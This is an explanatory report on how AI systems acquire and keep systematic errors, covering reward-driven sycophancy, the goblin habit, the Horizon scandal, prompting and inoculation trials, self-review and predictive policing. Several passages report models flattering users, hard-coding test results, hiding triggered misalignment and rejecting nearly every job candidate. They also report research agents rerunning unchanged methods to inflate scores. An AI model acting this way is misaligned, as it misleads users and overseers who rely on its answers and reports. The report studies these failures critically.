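The user trial was especially unlikely to catch this fault because it measured users' approval, which was also the source of the new reward. A longer or larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but not whether its answers were good for them. The testers' unease was the only check that used a different standard, and OpenAI gave it less weight because it was not quantified.

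OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users exposed the problem within days. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when other measures look good.

The causal evidence is weaker than in the health-care case. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

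### A habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published a year later, gives a more detailed account of how a reward led to a harmless habit. The company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed this in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher suggested also counting mentions of creatures. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit seemed minor, and no evaluation score had dropped.

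The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at where it occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To see whether training had added to it, the investigators compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher. The reward was a proxy for playfulness and unintentionally favoured creature metaphors.

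Yet the habit also appeared when users had not chosen the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by almost the same proportion as mentions with them, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy answers. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's own answers in later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with trolls, ogres, raccoons and pigeons.

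OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same tendency. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. Users could switch the instruction off because it changed only the model's input, not the tendency learned in its weights.

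A goblin in a metaphor does not make an answer false, so the habit was an error only because the developer did not want it. The case is useful mainly because the habit was easy to count by searching millions of answers for the word "goblin". A reward could accidentally encourage unjustified praise or subtly biased recommendations in the same way, but these would be much harder to find because no single word identifies them.

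### The Post Office and the presumption of a working computer

In 1999 Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system for its branches that did not use AI. Horizon showed shortfalls that had not occurred, and the Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting.

Suppose a fault makes the system record a £1,000 payment twice. The accounts will show £1,000 more than the till contains, and reprinting them will give the same figure. Counting the cash confirms that the till and the accounts disagree, but doesn't show which is wrong. Finding out requires examining how the system produced the figure.

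English law made this harder. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing it. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had complained to the commission that prosecutions might fail because its computer records did not meet the technical requirements. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

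Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the commission wrongly based its recommendation on simple breath-testing devices for alcohol. Someone can check such a device with a sample containing a known amount of alcohol, but a national accounting system has no equally simple test. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites the lawyer Paul Marshall, who says the commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to operators or caused by operators entering the wrong data.

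In principle, a defendant needs only a little evidence to rebut the presumption, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. If the challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But the Post Office held most of the relevant evidence about Horizon. It knew the system had bugs that a subpostmaster would not notice and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting, Solicitors Journal reports.

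Subpostmasters exposed the faults by suing the Post Office as a group. In December 2019 the High Court ruled against the Post Office on the reliability of Horizon as a whole, rather than on one branch's accounts at a time. The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash most of the rest. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions, while the Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015. The larger number probably includes prosecutions by other authorities.

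People still disagree about how much the presumption is to blame. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This is fair, since a prosecutor who hides known bugs might also assure a judge that the system works. However, the old rule would at least have required the Post Office to produce evidence about Horizon before relying on its figures, whereas under the presumption the defendants had to raise doubt first, without access to the records that would have supported it.

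Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records two ministers, from successive governments, resisting change for much the same practical reason. They argued that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so requiring proof that each device worked could delay trials. The ministry has suggested that the law might treat ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from evidence generated by software. A calculated shortfall, unlike a text message, depends on the software getting a calculation right.

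The government asked for evidence on possible reforms between January and April 2025. Early in 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69, so that prosecutors would again have to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated the issue on 10 March. Lord Beamish complained that the government had filed the reform under "too hard to deal with" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Other speakers mentioned a government plan to change the rules of criminal procedure, which would leave the presumption in place.

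Baroness Kidron said in the same debate that the presumption makes even less sense now that AI systems produce plausible but false information. She asked how a defendant could challenge such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Beamish raised Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program used in individual branches, which also contained errors. The first Capture conviction had just gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was opposing the challenge. The convicted subpostmaster had died, and her elderly husband was awaiting the result. In September 2026, the Ministry of Justice still listed its inquiry as a closed call for evidence.

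## Prompting trials: what instructions correct and what they leave in place

A prompt, such as OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, changes the score of each possible next word but leaves the model's weights as they are.

In the car wash example, "walk" scored 2 and "drive" scored 1. Suppose a user adds "First list everything that has to be at the destination", raising the score of "drive" to 4. At temperature 1, the probability of "drive" rises from 27% to 88%, and at temperature 0 the model recommends driving every time. The next user, who leaves the sentence out, gets "walk" again.

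An instruction can therefore bring out or suppress something the model has learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same knowledge of car washes when the STAR instructions were used alone and when a long product prompt cancelled their effect.

Instructions cannot make a model recall a fact it never learned. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model told to be accurate still has only about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date. Including the correct date in the prompt solves the problem.

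### Formatting, politeness and step-by-step reasoning

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much small changes in wording matter. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and asked each question 100 times per prompt at temperature zero. The standard prompt told the model to reply "The correct answer is", followed by the answer, and another prompt left that instruction out.

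The researchers report most results as differences from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The table shows these results as full scores, with the 25 points added back and rounded.

| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-4o, with format instruction | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o mini, with format instruction | GPT-4o mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all 100 runs | 30% | 22% | 30% | 17% |
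| In at least 90 runs | 36% | 30% | 33% | 23% |
| In at least 51 runs | 47% | 46% | 39% | 42% |

The format instruction substantially increased the number of questions that the models got right in every run. It made no clear difference to the number they got right in most runs, so someone who takes a majority vote over many runs would gain almost nothing from it. The researchers counted only right answers, so their figures don't show whether wrong answers also became more consistent.

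Over the whole test, GPT-4o did about equally well with "Please answer the following question" as with "I order you to answer the following question". But on one question, one wording did 61 percentage points better, and on another question, the other wording did 63 points better. Nobody could have predicted from the questions which wording would help.

Telling a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested this instruction on puzzles that require finding an abstract pattern, and found no overall improvement in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or a small open model. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on some sets of puzzles, but all three models got worse on another. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions about how people judge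 robots' behaviour. GPT-4 sometimes didn't follow the instruction, or gave its score before its reasons. When the researchers insisted on reasons first, its scores still matched people's judgements less well than without any such instruction.

These trials used models that answer directly unless told otherwise. Current reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering, so telling them to do so adds less. Asking them to reason for longer may not help much either, since Hägele and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between longer and shorter reasoning on the same question.

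### Instructions to abstain

Another common instruction tells the model to admit when it doesn't know. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models. The instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering when they should have abstained, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still did so 6% of the time. However, in one of the paper's two tests, the model was supposed to abstain on all 100 questions, so a model that refused every question would have got full marks.

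Abstaining is a drawback only on questions that the model could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models questions with two possible answers and an added "Unknown" option, then removed that option and repeated the questions on which they had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. The paper concludes that the extra option had biased them towards abstaining.

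That conclusion depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If the models could answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which makes k about a third. On the other two-thirds, "Unknown" was an honest reply. With the penalty of 3 points per wrong answer from the section on objectives, answering the full set would have scored 0.66 − 3 × 0.34 = −0.36 points per question, which is worse than abstaining. The models' explanations for abstaining were less defensible, because at least 94.6% of the time they described the question as impossible for anyone to answer.

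Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer and how often they make something up. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and made up answers to 30%, while Gemma declined about 3% and made up answers to 59%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions. The same instruction to abstain could therefore help Gemma but make Claude Sonnet 4 less useful.

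To follow an instruction to abstain, a model must recognise what it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 failed to do this when asked for Kalai's birthday, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models also fail on unanswerable questions. Its marking rules accept a reply that points out a flaw in the question, but not a direct answer without enough caveats.

### Source documents in the prompt

Developers can supply missing facts by having a program search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains that developers can then update the system's knowledge by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

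Developers often instruct a model to answer only from the passages retrieved for a question. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that obeyed this instruction completely. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents, and about six percentage points fewer with passages found by an ordinary search. Without documents, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage. Given true but irrelevant passages, it abstained on all 147 questions. The paper notes that the test without documents needed a different instruction, so the six-point gap is not an exact comparison.

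An instruction to answer only from search results stops the model from using what it learned in training. If the search finds the right passage for 78 of 100 questions, the model can answer at most 78 correctly, even if it could answer 84 without the search. The instruction doesn't have this drawback for questions about a company's holiday policy, which was not in the model's training data.

A wrong document then produces a reproducible error. If a hospital leaflet misprints a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg, a model that answers only from the leaflet will output 50 mg on every run. The error is at least easy to fix, because correcting the leaflet corrects every later answer.

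Some models have the opposite fault and answer from memory instead of from the documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists this among the common types of error, along with misreading the documents and inventing content. Developers can also filter what the search returns. In a method described by *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), a second model scores each document's relevance to the question, and the program searches the web if all the scores are low. This would remove irrelevant passages, but the misprinted leaflet would pass because it is highly relevant.

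### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and averaged the results.

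With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer would. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones, and smaller gender gaps favoured women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

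Asking the models to reason before deciding made the racial gap disappear, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

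The bias fell when the researchers changed the models' internal numbers instead of the prompt. They measured how those numbers differed, on average, between texts about Black and white people, and did the same for gender. Then they set every candidate's value to the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, for example, every candidate would get 4. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, while scores on a general-knowledge test fell by up to 3.7 points. This suggests that the anti-bias instructions had left the models' use of race and gender in place, and that the simple test had not triggered it.

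### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant for training examples that teach something useful together with something unwanted. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Two teams described the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and capital letters, and the model learned to use both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model replied in English but still often used capitals.

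They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The loss formula from the section on flawed data supports this. Each training step raises the score of the next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

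Instructions that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had little effect, which fits this explanation. In a further test, the researchers first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as telling the model directly to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than telling it directly to use capitals.

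Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, and to two other datasets, prevented most of the misaligned answers on other subjects. However, the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. Ordinary training on these examples taught a small Qwen model to cheat. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small differences in wording mattered. In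 a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

### What inoculation leaves behind

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two inoculated Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the training instruction, and almost never when it didn't. The paper takes this as evidence that the models had not deeply absorbed the behaviour. But they had still learned it, and other researchers have found that prompts which merely resemble the training instruction can bring such behaviour back.

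In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions but gave them when the prompt resembled the training prompts. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger misaligned answers, as Tan and colleagues had already seen with "You write secure code" in a model trained on insecure code. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

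Their results also qualify a finding from the section on flawed data, where mixing in enough secure code seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and saw almost no misalignment in GPT-4o on standard questions, even with 90% insecure code. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, a model trained on just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The clean data had kept the misalignment from showing up on the standard questions without removing it. In the original study, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching looked harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on such code also gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

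A developer who reran the standard questions would get the same clean result each time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the bad behaviour when they produce hidden states closer to those produced by the training instruction, which gives developers a way to choose better test prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented word as the instruction, since ordinary prompts would never contain it, but related prompts still increased misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair in which developers put the training instruction back and train the model to answer as it would without that instruction.

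Part of the apparent success may also come simply from using the same prompt throughout training. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, even if its words are arbitrary. Good behaviour then fades along with bad behaviour when the prompt is removed. Varying the wording during training restored the good behaviour but also brought back some of the bad.

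Correcting flattery requires a model to give the right answer as well as stop flattering the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the mathematics test used by Wichers and colleagues to stop models passing by a shortcut. On the rebuilt test, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

Inoculation can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues found that it often reduces misaligned answers even when the prompt contains a trigger, and they note that Anthropic has used it in training its own models. But a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that the bad behaviour has gone.

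### Does a fixed template make a system dependable?

Companies often use one prompt template for every request. This makes faults easier to trace, since a change in the output can't come from a change in the template. But users' questions, the retrieved documents and the model can still change. Karvonen and Marks kept their anti-bias instructions the same and saw the bias return when other text in the prompt changed. Users also phrase the same request in different ways, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents differ widely in how well they handle rewording.

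A fixed template can also make errors permanent, repeating them for every user who asks the same questions. If a company had chosen between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" for GPT-4o, the choice would barely have changed the model's average score, but the model would have answered some questions mostly right with one phrase and mostly wrong with the other.

The fault may be in the prompt template. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested models on tasks that require judging their own knowledge, and found that instructions forcing them to comply made performance collapse, especially when the prompt also contained threats. Removing the instruction restored performance even when the threats remained. A company that used such an instruction in its template would see poor results on every run and might blame the model.

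### What prompt trials can show

A prompt trial is good evidence of cause and effect because researchers can hold the model's weights fixed and change only the words. A success shows that the model could produce the right answer, but a failure is less informative because a different wording might have worked.

Results carry over poorly from one model to another. Meincke and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the summer of 2024, and warn that formatting may help or hurt depending on the model and the setting. The switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the hiring study shows how much two versions from the same company can differ, because the top-10% rule that worked as a test for one made the other reject nearly everyone. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to repeat its trials with its full prompt and the kinds of requests its users send.

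## Feedback studies: when loops correct errors and when they amplify them

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs, or people's reactions to them, shape its later inputs or training. Developers often rely on these loops to fix mistakes that better prompts don't. Whether a loop can remove a systematic error depends mainly on where the feedback comes from.

The taxi model from the theory section estimates 36 minutes for trips that average 30. If a developer uses the model to check its own estimate, the check may repeat the error, because the same weights produce both. Timing the trips with a stopwatch would expose the error. But suppose drivers see the estimate and take a break whenever they are ahead of schedule, so that trips start to take 36 minutes. New training data would then match the estimate, because the model's error has changed the trips.

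### Models that review their own answers

Several early studies reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of this improvement to the use of an answer key. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, as in some of the earlier studies, a program checked each attempt against the answer key and ended the process once the answer was right. In the other, the model kept or changed its answer without the key. The tests included school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

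| Model and test | First answer | After two self-reviews | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

With the answer key, a review can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the model gets extra attempts at the questions it got wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so even two random guesses among the other four would correct half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

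Without the answer key, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning. They also suggest that asking a model to look for problems can make it abandon a good answer, particularly on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant.

Having several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers was less accurate than taking a majority vote over independent answers. Three copies that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

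### Why a model approves its own mistakes

A review is informative only if the reviewer approves wrong answers less often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and a reviewer approves 95% of the right answers. If the reviewer approves only 20% of the wrong answers, 95% of the approved answers are right. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model and also approves 95% of the wrong answers, only 80% of the approved answers are right, the same as before the review.

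Consistent errors are especially likely to survive when a model checks its own work, because a model that gives the same wrong answer on every run will usually reach it again when it reworks the question. Mancoridis and Hitzig, who described the consistency dilemma, also cite studies in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is

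1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that corrects 60% of a user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 models not specially trained to reason was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could have corrected many of these mistakes. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

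However, Tsui had planted these errors. When he collected mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A planted error often contradicts information the model has learned, while its own errors may come from gaps in that information. Tsui's test doesn't show how many of the uncaught errors come from such gaps, but it does show that attributing a model's mistake to a user is usually not enough for the model to catch it.

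### When a second look helps

Self-review can still raise accuracy if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 open models. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ah.

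Two of the models show how much the starting accuracy matters. BoolQ, the second test in the table, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (35%) | 122 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19%) | 159 (5%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

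Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers on review. The small model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because so few of its first answers were right. At the large model's rates of correcting and introducing errors, a review lowers accuracy whenever more than about 87% of the first answers are right.

Reviews lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The models ran under different settings, and Zhang acknowledges gaps in the records, so these counts are only a rough guide. In one run with complete records, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right and changed none of its answers. It explicitly kept 869 of them, at least 336 of which must have been wrong.

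Zhang also trained a program to predict from the first answer whether a review would help. On BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing only the answers the program selected raised it to 86.0%. The program was trained on questions with known answers, so this was no longer purely self-review. It failed on the causal test, where reviews raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the program to select answers for review left it at 56.1%.

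Newer models do better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT problems, in which the model has to choose which variables are true to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. When the models reviewed their own answers, they corrected about 66% of their errors on average and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

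The formula gave the models a way to check their answers that did not depend on their first attempt. Questions about obscure facts offer no such check. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of just over one percentage point.

### What reasoning models do after finding an answer

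Reasoning models often check their work before they reply. Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot for planted errors, and linked this to training examples that contain many corrections.

Yet once these models reach an answer, they rarely change it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models checked their work on five mathematics tests after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Many of the confirmed answers were right, so the 90% is not a failure rate. But the checks used 17% to 48% of the tokens and improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

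More recent studies found similar results. *FoE* (2026) compared a reasoning model's first solution to a problem with the alternatives it wrote afterwards. In the first solution, 67.1% of the model's responses to errors were true corrections. In the alternatives, 64.2% were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and another 31.1% left the error uncorrected. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checks after the first answer fixed five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by correcting the format. For QwQ, another reasoning model, the checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong.

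These findings are compatible if reasoning models correct many slips while working towards an answer but seldom change the answer once they have reached it. A long check at the end of a reply is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Checks from outside the model

An external check uses information that the model did not supply, such as the answer key in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Scores rose with the key and fell without it. Developers with a complete answer key would not need the model's answers, so in practice they use other checks, each of which can correct only the errors it detects.

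- Program tests can show that code gives a wrong result on a particular input, but the tests can be faulty too, as in the coding benchmarks.
- A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It can't tell whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Someone who wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "some even number", will get a valid proof from 4 = 2 + 2.
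- Measured outcomes can reveal an error that no rerun would. The taxi trips have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, so the average of 16 timed trips has a standard error of 0.75 minutes, easily precise enough to reveal a six-minute bias. But the timed trips have to represent the ones people will take.
- Experts can correct labels before a developer retrains the model. In the wolf example, the retrained program would keep calling white wolves dogs until a ranger had corrected more than half of their labels. A developer who tested only the first batch of corrections might wrongly conclude that expert feedback doesn't work.

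### Automated researchers with fixed tests

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a large automated loop around external checks. They made research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked on each problem and shared their results.

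On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

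For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly reduced the behaviour in simulated conversations. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over. A method that exploits the quirks of one test is less likely to do well on several different ones.

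The agents' best method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on each of the seven behaviours for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

That noise also gave the agents a way to cheat. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 4.6 points above the method's true level. Averaging the reruns would have given a more accurate score.

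Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for how a model will misbehave in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their loop also works only on failures that someone already knows how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves tasks without clear tests. On those tasks, people and agents may miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a model that is still unsafe. The successful results on ten measurable behaviours do not refute this argument, because it concerns tasks that lack clear tests.

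### Predictive policing: data that the system creates

Some systems make decisions that determine what data they collect. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police officers discover crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model based on drawing coloured balls from an urn to work out what happens when a program sends officers to places with more recorded crime.

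Suppose districts A and B have the same true crime rate, but past records contain 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B.

1. Each day, the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching district and returns the ball.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ, which is the same in both districts.
3. If the officer discovers one, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

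When the program first adds a ball, it is red with probability 0.6, so the expected share of red balls becomes

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.60.

The same calculation applies at every later step. If the urn holds N balls and a share s of them are red, the expected share after another addition is (sN + s)/(N + 1) = s. The expected share therefore stays at 0.60, although the correct share is 0.50. More data doesn't correct the old records, because those records determine where the new data comes from.

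In each simulation, the share settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has a mean of 0.60. About 95% of simulations end between 0.50 and 0.69. Rerunning the simulation with new seeds would reveal this spread, but averaging the results would give 0.60 again.

If the true crime rates in two districts differ even slightly, one district eventually gets almost every patrol. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%, while dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52%. This happens because officers discover crime slightly more often in B, and each discovery makes later patrols there more likely.

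The takeover can take a very long time, however. Ignoring random variation, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If A starts at 60 and B at 40, B catches up only when both counts reach about 3,460, which would take one officer roughly 65,000 daily patrols, or 178 years. When the districts are this similar, the old records matter far more in practice than the eventual takeover.

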